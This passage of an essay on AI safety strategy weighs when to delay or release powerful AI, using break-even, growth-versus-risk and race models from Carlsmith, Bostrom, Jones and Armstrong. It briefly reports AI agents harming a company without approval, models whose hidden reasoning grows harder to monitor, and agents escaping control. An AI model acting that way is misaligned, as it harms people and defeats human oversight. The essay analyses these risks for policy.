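so the work helps only if $a$ is greater than $b$. A project that brings safety forward by six months and capability by two closes four months of the gap. One that brings both forward by six closes none of it, and leaves everyone six months less to prepare in other ways.

Training on human preferences is hard to classify as safety or capability research. When Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 this way, it became much better at doing what people asked, though its scores on standard tests fell. Hendrycks and Mazeika count following clear instructions as a general capability, so by their test, training for helpfulness looks largely like capability research despite the lower scores. By the same test, training a model to refuse dangerous requests looks more like safety research, even though the technique is the same.

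Researchers still disagree about whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has done more good than harm. Paul Christiano, who helped develop it at OpenAI, argued in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that researchers needed a simple working method before they could study harder problems, such as supervising a model whose work people can't check. He also thought that holding RLHF back would have created an overhang, a stock of unused capability that would let progress jump later. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that the commercial success of ChatGPT, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, drew a great deal of money into the AI race.

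The disagreement is mostly about what would have happened without the safety researchers' work. If companies would soon have found another way to make models follow instructions, the researchers did less harm than Habryka fears, but they also deserve less credit for the benefits. Someone probably would have found one fairly soon, given how much a usable assistant was worth, but there is no way to check.

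Interpretability, the study of a model's internal calculations, does better on the test. Knowing what a calculation represents doesn't by itself raise any score, but it can help capability researchers. *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) describes a faster kind of language model whose design drew on interpretability research into how models continue patterns.

Safety work can also indirectly lead companies to build more capable models. If interpretability researchers learned to read GPT-6 Astra's hidden reasoning, OpenAI would lose its main reason for limiting that reasoning and could build a more capable model. Economists call this sort of response risk compensation. *Notes on risk compensation* describes a simple game in which an AI company fixes its level of capability first and outsiders then add safety work. More safety work always improves the chance of survival when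 the moves happen in that order, but companies can also raise capability in response to safety work.

Suppose the yearly chance of a disaster is 1% multiplied by capability and divided by safety. With capability at 2 and safety at 1, the chance is 2%. If outsiders double safety to 2 and the company keeps capability at 2, the chance falls to 1%. But if the company was content with a 2% chance, it raises capability to 4 and the chance returns to 2%. The extra capability may be useful to people, but they are no safer than before.

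This makes the test harder to apply than it looks, because $b$ depends on what companies do with the research. Automated alignment research raises the same problem, since an agent that can run experiments on honesty can probably run them on programming too. The test is most useful for choosing between projects. A researcher who could work either on detecting deception or on making models better at long tasks can tell which is more likely to close the gap without exact numbers.

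### Resilience and AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also want to strengthen defences, but they reject the idea of a race against superintelligence. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world greatly, but over decades and with people in control.

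Their argument depends on separating the invention of AI methods from the products companies build with them and from people's adoption of those products. Methods can improve quickly while adoption stays slow, particularly where mistakes are dangerous. They examined about 50 uses of software to predict people's behaviour, such as the risk that someone will commit a crime, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. One newer tool, for predicting sepsis in hospital patients, did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in use. Even when many people adopt a tool, they may use it little. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

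If that's right, society will usually have time to notice harm and respond. After automated trading apparently contributed to a sudden stock market crash in 2010, regulators added circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too fast. Narayanan and Kapoor think defences against misuse belong mainly where people use the systems. With phishing, for example, a model can't verify that a request for a polite email from a bank comes from a bank, but an email provider can check where the message came from and whether its link is dangerous.

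They also argue that drastic restraint would make matters worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Limiting powerful AI to a few companies would concentrate power, create single points of failure, and leave fewer people able to build defences. Their strongest argument is that better email filters and hospital backups are worth having whether or not superintelligence arrives.

The case against restraint depends on the forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they consider the median outcome and don't put probabilities on the others. But a precaution can be worthwhile even if the danger is unlikely, which is why people buy fire insurance without expecting a fire. Suppose restraint loses society 10 units of benefit if AI is a normal technology, and prevents 200 units of harm if it isn't. Restraint is then worthwhile once the chance that AI isn't normal passes about 5%. If restraint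 had only a one-in-four chance of working, the threshold would be about 17%. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that 10 units is far too low an estimate of the harm from concentrating so much power, and nobody has a good way to estimate that harm.

Slow adoption in hospitals, courts and power stations would support their view, as would a widening gap between what models do in tests and what organisations get out of them. It would count against their view if organisations quickly handed dangerous decisions to AI without checking its work, or if AI systems began improving their successors so fast that nobody had time to adapt.

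The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Models could complete much longer tasks, and Anthropic's agents beat the human proposals on several alignment problems, which makes rapid self-improvement somewhat more plausible. But these are advances in methods, and Narayanan and Kapoor never denied that methods could advance quickly. The attack on Hugging Face counts more against their view, because AI agents harmed a company in a way their developer hadn't approved. People investigated and responded afterwards, as resilience requires, but learning from accidents is an adequate defence only if society can survive every accident.

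Narayanan and Kapoor had narrowed their claim by then. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written with Daniel Kokotajlo and other forecasters who expect a much faster transition, they agreed that AI that can do essentially everything people can would not be a normal technology if it arrived and spread in the near future. The two groups still disagree, largely over whether such AI is close.

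Slow adoption can delay protective technology. A hospital that takes ten years to adopt an AI diagnostic tool may also take years to adopt an AI security tool, while criminals can use AI without approval from a regulator or a procurement committee. So slow adoption gives society time to deal with AI's effects on ordinary work, but it probably gives attackers an advantage.

### Where defence falls short

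Attackers need only one way in, so defenders have to cover all of them. If a company runs 100 programs and each has an independent 1% chance of containing a flaw that an attacker can find, the chance that at least one program has such a flaw is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63%. To bring that down to 5%, the company has to make each program about 20 times less likely to have one.

But an attacker usually has to do more than get in. If there are six more steps and defenders have a 25% chance of noticing each, the attacker completes them all unnoticed $0.75^6$ of the time, or about 18%. The overall chance of success falls from 63% to 11%. Defenders can therefore do quite well without perfect software if they assume that someone will get in and plan to catch them afterwards. This approach helps much less against an engineered virus, which may spread widely after a single release.

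A sudden jump in capability could upset these calculations. *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc*, a post on LessWrong, raises the possibility that a small lead in intelligence gives a very large advantage in attack, and that offence wins at some point during a rapid takeoff. Nobody has tested this, and defenders might have the lead. Still, the possibility is a reason not to assume that a balance lasting decades will hold through a much faster change.

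Protection can also make its owner more aggressive. *Beyond Defensive Technology* points out that a country with better bunkers may be more willing to start a war. Nielsen gives the example of the missile shield Ronald Reagan proposed in the 1980s. It looked purely defensive, but many analysts thought it would weaken deterrence, because a country that feared retaliation less might be more willing to strike first.

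Because it can be unclear whether a technology is defensive, developers can easily apply the label to whatever they already want to build. Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies worth getting early, arguing that it could help with other dangers such as nanotechnology. Nielsen objects that superintelligence would make things worse if it helped attackers more than defenders. He has also heard some well-informed people call brain-computer interfaces obviously defensive and others call them obviously offensive. Buterin found that some people adopted the d/acc label but described their own focus as "OFFENSE".

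Buterin admits that some technologies will be hard to classify, but thinks the distinction is still useful, much as "freedom" is a useful word despite arguments about what it covers. His view seems reasonable for air filters and encryption. It is less convincing for a frontier model that a company calls defensive because it can find software flaws, since the same model can exploit them. A funder could ask the company which danger the model is meant to reduce, who will get it first, how long fixes will take to reach users, and what result would persuade the company to hold it back. Nielsen recommends that independent people with different views make these judgements and repeat them regularly, because a technology that helps defenders now may help attackers more within a year.

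## Deciding how fast to go

Better defences make a new AI system less dangerous, but somebody still has to decide when to release it. Rivals who won't wait make that decision harder, but it would be hard even for a single careful developer who controlled how fast AI advances and wanted what was best for everyone.

*The Social Control of Technology* (David Collingridge, 1980) describes a dilemma that this developer would face. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its effects to see what needs changing. By the time they know the effects, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. A city that banned cars from its centre in 1905 would have inconvenienced only a few rich drivers, but hardly anyone could have foreseen the traffic and smog the ban would prevent. By 1965 the traffic and smog were obvious, but thousands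 of people had no other way to get to work.

Collingridge's advice to prefer choices that people can correct later is good, but it doesn't tell the developer how long to wait, because waiting also does harm. If AI could cure a disease and reduce poverty, a delay would mean that some people die of the disease and others stay poor for longer. But if the developer hurries, it may release a system that kills a great many people or that nobody can shut down. Humanity as a whole can make up for a delay but not for a catastrophe, though the delay is irreversible for someone who dies a year before the cure.

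### The break-even sum

About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but is writing only for himself, gets this figure from about 60 million deaths among 8 billion people. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) gives 170,000 deaths a day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.78%.

Suppose a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, would prevent almost all deaths if it worked and kill everyone if it failed. If it were delayed by a year, about 60 million people would die who could have been saved. Lowering the chance of killing everyone by one percentage point would save 80 million lives on average. So the delay is worthwhile if it lowers that chance by more than 0.75 percentage points.

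This slightly overstates what the delay has to achieve, because the people who die while waiting would have been saved only if the launch had gone well. If $m$ is the share of people who die in a year, $p_0$ the risk of launching now and $p_1$ the risk of launching in a year, the two choices are equally good when

$$p_0 - p_1 = m(1 - p_1).$$

If the risk after a delay is 20%, the delay has to lower the risk by only 0.6 percentage points to be worthwhile. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) gives the same rule for the survival of humanity, with $m$ as the yearly chance of extinction from other causes.

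The break-even point is lower if the technology is less useful. If it would prevent only half of all deaths, a year's delay means 30 million preventable deaths, and the break-even point falls to about 0.375 percentage points. Counting years of life instead of lives can also lower it. The people who die in a given year are mostly old, and a technology that cured their diseases without slowing ageing might give them ten more years each. A catastrophe would take about 40 years from the average person. Counted this way, the break-even point for a technology that prevents all of a year's deaths is about 0.19 percentage points.

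How long to wait also depends on how quickly the safety gains shrink. If the risk starts at 10% and safety work removes a quarter of what remains each year, the first year lowers the risk by 2.5 points, the fifth by 0.79 and the sixth by 0.59. With the full death rate at stake, the developer should launch after five years. Here are the best waiting times for three rates of progress, all starting from a 10% risk:

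| What counts | Approximate break-even fall in a year | Safety work removes a quarter of the risk each year | A tenth | A twentieth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People now alive, if AI would prevent all deaths | 0.75 points | 5 years | 4 years | Launch now |
| People now alive, if AI would prevent half of deaths | 0.375 points | 7 years | 10 years | 7 years |
| The survival of humanity, if other threats carry a 0.1% risk a year | 0.1 points | 12 years | 22 years | 32 years |

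The first two rows leave out people not yet born. The last row is for someone who cares above all that humanity has a future. It uses Carlsmith's figure for the yearly risk of extinction from threats such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, and assumes that a safe superintelligence would end those threats.

Without those other threats, this person would wait far longer. If humanity could flourish for another billion years, a year's delay would lose one year of that future, while cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save ten million years on average. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) makes this kind of argument and concludes that even very long delays can be best if they reduce the risk of extinction.

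Carlsmith thinks a well-coordinated world that cared about future generations would probably do well to delay for at least a few years, and perhaps for quite a bit longer. He expects the first years of extra safety work to lower the risk by more than the break-even amount fairly easily. But a risk of 1% can't fall by 0.75 percentage points a year for long, and he criticises people who would keep delaying over a risk of 1% or less without asking how fast it is falling.

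### Wealth against survival

AI could raise incomes as well as lengthen lives. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for becoming richer. In his first, simple model, AI raises everyone's consumption by $g = 10\%$ for each year of use and carries a chance $\delta$ of ending the world in each of those years. After $T$ years, consumption per person has grown from $c_0$ to $c_0e^{gT}$, and the world has survived with probability $e^{-\delta T}$.

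Jones measures how good a year of life is with a standard formula:

$$u(c) = \bar{u} + \frac{c^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma} \quad (\gamma > 1), \qquad u(c) = \bar{u} + \log c \quad (\gamma = 1).$$

Here $\gamma$ is risk aversion, which sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and $\bar{u}$ is a constant that makes being alive better than being dead. People should keep using the AI until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, reaches $g/\delta$. In the United States a year of life is usually estimated to be worth roughly \$250,000 and yearly consumption is about \$40,000 per person, so a year of life is now worth about 6 years of consumption.

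With $\delta = 1\%$, the target is $10/1 = 10$. If $\gamma = 1$, the value of a year of life is $6 + \log c$, with today's consumption set to 1. It reaches 10 when $c = e^4$, or about 55. People should then use the AI for 40 years, by which time they are 55 times as rich and have taken a one-in-three risk of extinction. If $\gamma = 2$, the value is $7c - 1$, which reaches 10 when $c = 11/7 \approx 1.57$. Then they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk. If $\gamma = 3$, they should stop after 2.4 years, when they have taken a 2% risk.

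The acceptable risk falls sharply because wealth can add only a limited amount to the value of a life when $\gamma$ is above 1. With $\gamma = 2$, the formula becomes $u(c) = 7 - 1/c$. Life today scores 6, and life with infinite wealth scores 7. Nobody should take more than a one-in-seven chance of losing 6 to gain 1. The limit is even lower in Jones's second model, where consumption would grow by 2% a year without AI, which makes the alternative to AI better. With $\gamma = 2$, this halves the limit to one in 14, or 7.1%.

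The result also depends heavily on $\delta$. If $\delta$ is 2% a year instead of 1%, the target is 5, below today's value of 6, so people shouldn't use the AI at all, even if $\gamma = 1$. Jones says he made up both rates.

His second model replaces the yearly danger with a single risk at launch, and allows AI to halve the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year. These are the largest risks worth taking:

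| Risk aversion ($\gamma$) | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When $\gamma$ is 2 or 3, halving the death rate justifies a far greater risk than making everyone infinitely rich, because extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra consumption does. So someone who expects AI to make people richer should be much more cautious than someone who expects it to make people live longer, even if the two agree about the danger.

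Caring more about the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. Jones lowered the discount rate, which sets how much less future welfare counts than present welfare. With infinite wealth, $\gamma = 2$ and no change in the death rate, the acceptable risk fell from 7.1% to 3.1%, because more was at stake. When AI also halved the death rate, the acceptable risk rose from 30.4% to 91.2%. This last result deserves little weight, because Jones's formula divides by a rate that had shrunk to 0.05%, so a slightly different assumption would change the total enormously. In a simpler example where AI doubles the length of every life, he gets an acceptable risk of 50%.

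In this model, poorer people should be more willing to gamble, because extra consumption benefits them more. That doesn't entitle rich countries to gamble on their behalf.

Jones leaves out the possibility of waiting while safety improves, so his model isn't a guide to when to launch. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs* (Houlden, 2024) added it. In August 2025 Houlden announced that an error had stopped his program from finding the best overall answer, and that the corrected code favoured a pause in some cases. Models like these can be useful for seeing what an answer depends on, but setting policy by their exact numbers would be unwise.

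### Adopting slowly while learning

Jones's developer already knows the risk, but in practice people learn about a technology's risks partly by using it, which is the other half of Collingridge's dilemma. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) model how fast the sectors of an economy should adopt a technology when society can learn about its dangers over time. They find that adoption should be gradual and usually convex, starting slowly and then speeding up.

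A made-up example shows why waiting can be right even for a technology that is worth having. Suppose AI would benefit an industry by 1 unit a year for 20 years if it is safe, but there is a 20% chance that it isn't, in which case adopting it does 8 units of irreversible damage. If people could never find out whether it is safe before adopting it, they should adopt it, because the expected gain is $0.8 \times 20 - 0.2 \times 8 = 14.4$. But if they will find out in a year, they should wait. They lose a year's benefit if the AI is safe and avoid all the damage if it isn't, so the expected gain rises to $0.8 \times 19 = 15.2$.

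*Regulating Transformative Technologies* finds that faster technical progress is a reason to adopt later when the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity. In the example, adopting a year early gains 0.8 units on average from the extra benefit and loses 1.6 from possible damage. If the AI becomes three times as productive and the damage stays the same, the gain rises to 2.4 and it's better to adopt at once. But if the damage triples too, the loss rises to 4.8, and the net loss from adopting early triples from 0.8 to 2.4.

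One of the main questions is therefore which case applies to AI. Because many experts fear that more capable systems will do more harm, through misuse or by causing a catastrophe themselves, Acemoglu and Lensman assume that damage rises with productivity. This seems likely for weapons and for agents that escape control, but less likely for a mistaken diagnosis, which does about as much harm whether a strong or a weak model makes it.

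Gans (2024) describes this reason for delay as a precautionary motive. It applies only if the damage is hard to undo, because otherwise people could adopt the technology and drop it if it went wrong. They also have to learn something while they wait. If nobody runs better tests during a year of delay, that year has the same drawbacks as any other, but the developer learns nothing from it.

Using AI in a few places first is often a good way to learn, since a hospital that tries a diagnostic tool on one ward can count the tool's mistakes. But small trials work poorly for dangers that appear only once a system is very capable or very widely used. Testing an agent in a hundred offices may not show a company what a million copies would do together.

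Businesses also won't adopt AI at the best speed on their own if other people bear part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of disinformation that harms democracy disastrously but profits social media companies. According to Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI*, their tentative remedy combines a tax on machine learning with limits on its use in particular sectors. The tax alone is generally not enough because it would slow harmless uses as much as dangerous ones.

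### Bostrom's case for a short delay

In his 2026 paper, Bostrom considers only what would be best for people already alive. This in effect sets aside the future generations who were central to *Astronomical Waste*, so the two papers can reach very different conclusions without contradicting each other.

He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise be fatal. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he assumes, medicine could keep everyone's yearly chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old today, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, and $x$ is the chance that launching kills everyone, then launching gives people longer lives on average when

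$$(1 - x) \times 1400 > 40,$$

or when $x$ is below about 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years, the limit is 33%, and if it also made life twice as good, 67%. The 97% limit therefore comes almost entirely from the assumption about ageing.

A developer who can wait has a better choice. In the next model, safety work removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year. These are some of the best waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, by the risk at the start:

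| Share of risk removed each year | 5% risk | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk | 99% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

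Very fast and very slow progress in reducing the risk both favour launching early. If the risk halves every year, a delay of a few years is enough, and if it hardly falls, there is little to gain by waiting. Progress between these extremes favours the longest delays.

One assumption makes these waits shorter than the world's actual death rate would. The model gives everyone the same chance of dying each year, and to make the average remaining life 40 years, that chance has to be $1/40$, or 2.5%. That's more than three times the share of people who really die in a year, because most people alive today are young and will die decades from now. If $m_0$ is the yearly chance of dying before launch, $m_1$ the chance afterwards, and $\lambda$ the rate at which the risk falls, the best time to launch is when the risk has come down to

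$$p^* = \frac{m_0 - m_1}{\lambda + m_0}.$$

If safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year, $\lambda$ is about 0.105. With $m_0 = 2.5\%$, the developer should launch when the risk is 18.6%, so if the risk starts at 20%, the wait is only eight months, as in the table. With $m_0 = 0.75\%$, the developer should wait until the risk falls to 6%, which takes about 11 years. The true wait is somewhat shorter, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. Still, the change from months to roughly a decade undermines the case for hurrying in this example.

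The best wait also depends on how Bostrom values future years. In one version he discounts them by 3%, which makes a very long life worth less and so lengthens many of the waits. With a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, the best wait goes from nothing to 29 years. Making life after launch twice as good brings it back to nothing. He also allows for people valuing each extra year less than the last, but his main setting is mild, with a $\gamma$ of 0.26. Jones's $\gamma$ of 2 or 3 applies to consumption instead of years of life, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable, but they help explain why an economist can be so much more cautious about wealth than Bostrom is about longer lives.

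Bostrom's fuller model assumes that safety work goes fastest just after developers have a superintelligence they could launch, because they can then study the real system. In one scenario, the work removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% for the next year, 5% for the five years after that, and then 2%. The best pause is 0.3 years if the risk starts at 5%, 1.3 years if it starts at 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80%. Each pause ends exactly when one of these periods does, so the lengths mostly reflect his guess about when safety work will slow down.

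The death rate matters less here. When Bostrom cut it to about 0.07% a year before launch, the best pause was still 1.3 years for a 20% risk, though it rose to 6.3 years for a 50% risk. He takes the motto "swift to harbor, slow to berth" from results like these, which means getting to the capability quickly, then pausing briefly before using it fully.

This advice depends on the assumption that the most useful safety work comes last. The experiments on automated alignment research somewhat support that assumption, because stronger models could do more of the work. The decline in monitorability from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra is evidence against it, since a more capable system may be harder to study. A developer that moves quickly in the early stages also needs to be sure that it can stop later.

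Bostrom's best addition is to replace a fixed launch date with one that depends on test results, so that the developer launches earlier if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. Across eight scenarios, testing lengthened the average wait in four and shortened it in the other four, and it always improved the expected outcome. In the scenario above, though, the average risk at launch was still 20.6% with testing, compared with 22.9% without. Few people would call a system with a one-in-five chance of killing everyone safe enough to launch, even if launching it maximised their life expectancy.

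Critics have objected to the values behind the calculation. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls its support for going faster "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. In Bostrom's model, older people should generally want superintelligence sooner than younger people do, assuming both groups think it equally dangerous.

In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader pointed out that people care about things besides life-years, such as the world not ending, and that patients can normally refuse surgery. Another argued that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the view as a complete ethics and was exploring the implications of one part of a wider view. That is a fair defence of the paper, but a government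 shouldn't use it to decide how long to wait without adding the parts he left out. Carlsmith regards ignoring future people as a glaring moral omission here.

### What a pause might store up

Bostrom also lists ways a pause could go wrong, and one of them would affect even a developer with no rivals. Suppose the pause stops developers from training larger models, but factories keep making chips and researchers keep improving methods. The unused chips and methods form an overhang, like the one Christiano thought holding back RLHF would create, and capability could jump when the pause ends. People would then face a much stronger system without having had time to adapt to the ones in between.

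Suppose better chips and methods together allow a training run four times as large each year, counting better methods as extra computing. After a two-year ban on larger runs, the first new run could be 16 times as large as the last one before the ban. Without the ban, people would have had a model from a run four times as large to learn from before the run 16 times as large.

The objection is weaker than it sounds in one respect, because the first model after the ban is no more capable than the one people would have had by then anyway. The ban removes an intermediate model but gives researchers two more years to study weaker systems. Whether that is an improvement depends on what they would have learned from the intermediate model. Losing that model could be serious if it would have revealed a new kind of failure.

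The size of the jump also depends on what else the pause slows. Companies may buy fewer chips if they can't use them to train larger models. If growth in chips and methods drops from fourfold to twofold a year, the jump after a two-year pause would be fourfold instead of 16-fold. A pause that also covered chip production would make the jump smaller still, but it would do more damage to the rest of the economy.

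The developer doesn't have to use the whole overhang at once, either. It could allow each run to be at most twice as large as the last, with a round of tests between runs. At one doubling every three months, runs would grow 16-fold a year while chips and methods kept improving fourfold a year, so the overhang would last another two years. Measured in doublings, progress would be twice as fast as usual, but people would see every step. Carlsmith favours this general approach. He thinks it is misleading to imagine one long pause after which development resumes unchanged, and wants restraint to apply again at each new level of capability.

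The overhang objection is therefore strongest against a long pause that covers only training, lets chips and methods keep advancing, and ends all at once. It has little force against holding a finished model for six weeks of tests, since little builds up in that time. In the extreme version of the objection, a pause lasts until someone can build a dangerous system on an ordinary computer and nobody can enforce any limits. This is a real problem for a permanent ban, but much less of one for a pause of a year or two.

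A pause might also never end. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps deciding "not today". Even if everyone's preferences are consistent, the people in charge may always be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades, and by then a new group will have replaced them. A developer that pauses should therefore say in advance what evidence would make it resume. Demanding formal proof of safety could accidentally make the pause permanent, because people can prove so little about general systems.

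### The value of being able to slow down

A developer that isn't yet convinced it should slow down can still prepare to do so. Carlsmith calls this "building the brakes", and he thinks the case for it is especially strong because the developer may get much better evidence of danger later.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the next system is dangerous, with a 40% chance of killing everyone, and that it's otherwise safe. Two years of extra work would cut the 40% to 10%. About 1.5% of people die in two years, and the safe system would have saved nearly all of them. The developer has three plans:

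- If it never slows down, the expected loss is $0.1 \times 40\% = 4\%$ of everyone alive.
- If it always waits two years, the loss is $0.1 \times 10\% = 1\%$ from the system and about 1.5% from the delay, or 2.5% in all.
- If it waits only when tests show danger, the loss is 1% from the system and about 0.15% from the delay, or 1.15%.

The best of the three plans is the one that lets the developer slow down, even though nine times out of ten the developer never does. Being able to slow down makes control easier late in a technology's life, when Collingridge thought people would understand its effects but could do little about them.

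But the third plan depends on reliable tests. If the tests miss half of all dangerous systems, the plan's expected loss rises to about 2.6%, slightly worse than always waiting. Unreliable tests are therefore a reason to slow down before there is clear evidence of danger, or to spend more on testing. A developer that says it will stop when it finds a problem should be able to show that its tests would detect one.

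The developer also needs a way to act on what it finds. It has to decide who can order a stop, keep enough money to survive one, and avoid promising customers a release date it may have to miss. Carlsmith points out that frontier AI relies on large numbers of chips from a very specific supply chain, which gives governments a way to monitor and control it. He wants these controls to include a process for approving systems that meet the standard. Without one, people who expect AI to do a lot of good have strong reason to oppose the controls.

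Building the means to slow or stop AI development has drawbacks, and an authority strong enough to halt it everywhere could abuse its power. Carlsmith takes these concerns seriously and accepts that the available ways to slow down could do more harm than good, even while some danger from AI remains. But in the idealised case of one careful developer with no rivals, it's hard to see a good argument against being able to stop.

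### Disagreements about facts and about values

People can disagree about how fast to go because they expect different things to happen. They may have different estimates of how dangerous the next system is, how much another year of safety work would reduce the danger, or how many deaths AI would prevent. They may also disagree about whether a pause would build up an overhang, or whether tests would reveal a dangerous system before its release. Evidence can narrow all of these disagreements, but some of it may come too late, and nobody can measure the chance of extinction through repeated trials.

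The rate at which safety work reduces risk is probably the most useful thing to measure, because every model that allows waiting depends on it. Developers could at least track this rate for failures they can already detect, such as deception, by recording how much each month of work reduces them in new AI systems. These measurements would be an imperfect guide to rarer dangers, but better than the rates Bostrom and Jones had to assume.

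Other disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. People differ about how much future generations count, whether a welfare gain in 50 years matters less than the same gain today, and whether it's fair to risk a child's life to save an old person who has no time to wait. Many people also think that a 10% chance of human extinction is much worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones's model treats the two as equally bad, since each gives an individual a 10% chance of dying, and he acknowledges that a different view could justify more caution. Surveys can measure how common each of these views is, but they can't establish which is right.

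Suppose two people agree that launching now carries a 10% risk, that each year of work would cut the remaining risk by 5%, and that a safe superintelligence would end ordinary deaths and other threats of extinction. By the break-even calculation, the one who counts only people now alive should launch today, while the one who cares most about humanity's survival should wait 32 years.

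## Why competing developers cut corners

The careful developer in the previous section could wait for better safety work and lose only time. A developer with rivals may wait and see one of them release the dangerous system anyway. So each developer can have good reason to take less care than it would without rivals, even if all of them understand the danger and would rather go slowly together.

### A race won by skipping precautions

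In a simple model from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability $c$, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a level of precaution $s$ between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). The team with the highest $c - s$ finishes first. Its AI works safely with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

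A team scores 1 if its own AI succeeds, $1 - e$ if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where $e$ is the enmity between teams. At $e = 0$ a team doesn't mind who wins, and at $e = 1$ a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A second parameter, $\mu$, sets how much skill matters. When $\mu$ is large, a team gains little by skimping on precautions.

Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All $n$ teams take the same precaution $s$, and one of them considers lowering it by a small amount $\varepsilon$. Its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth $s - s(1-e) = se$, so the team gains $\varepsilon se/\mu$. But it had a $1/n$ chance of winning anyway, and in those cases the extra risk loses it $\varepsilon/n$. Teams stop cutting when the gain and the loss are equal:

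$$s = \frac{\mu}{en},$$

or at $s = 1$ if the formula gives more than that. With $\mu = 1$ and $e = 1$, two teams take half of the possible precautions, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams take a fifth, and it is 80%. Each extra team makes every other team less likely to win, so a team has less to lose by making its own victory dangerous.

Knowing who is ahead makes things worse. The most capable team then always wins, but only by limiting its precautions. If the leader takes precaution $s$ and is ahead by $\Delta$, the second team can overtake only by taking less precaution than $s - \Delta$. Overtaking is worth about $s - \Delta$ to the second team, and letting the leader win is worth $s(1-e)$, where $e$ is the enmity between the teams. To make overtaking pointless, the leader has to keep its precaution down to $\Delta/e$. At full enmity ($e = 1$), a leader that is 0.2 ahead takes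 a fifth of the possible precautions and runs an 80% risk of disaster.

These are the chances of disaster from the paper's formulas when $\mu = 2$:

| What teams know | Two teams, $e = 1$ | Five teams, $e = 1$ | Two teams, $e = 0.5$ | Five teams, $e = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

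There are exceptions. If teams know only their own capability, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With $\mu = 10$ and $e = 1$, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%. When skill matters little and enmity is low, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own. With two teams, $\mu = 0.5$ and $e = 0.25$, the risk is 42% instead of 73%.

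In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers knew almost nothing about any team's capability, including their own, because no one knew how hard the problem was. Companies now publish test results with every release, so the bottom row of the table is probably more realistic. But the model treats all precautions as equally slow. A filter that adds 1% to a company's computing would hardly change the company's place in a race, while a six-week delay could, so the pressure to cut safeguards should be strongest for those that take time.

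### Spending a safety breakthrough on speed

Cheaper safeguards may not make AI less risky, according to a model by Robert Trager and colleagues described in Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*. In one hypothetical scenario, researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems and tell every company about it. A few years later, the systems on sale are as risky as before, because the companies have used the breakthrough to make them more capable. This is the risk compensation discussed earlier, and competition strengthens it because a company that keeps the extra safety can lose to one that trades it for performance.

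The exception is a company that can't get much more performance at any reasonable price. In the earlier made-up example, the yearly chance of disaster was 1% multiplied by capability and divided by safety, and the company raised capability to keep that chance at 2%. Suppose several companies do this, but none can afford to raise capability above 3. Until safety reaches 1.5, they raise capability along with it and the chance stays at 2%. After that, capability stays at 3, so the chance falls to 1.5% when safety reaches 2 and to 1% when it reaches 3.

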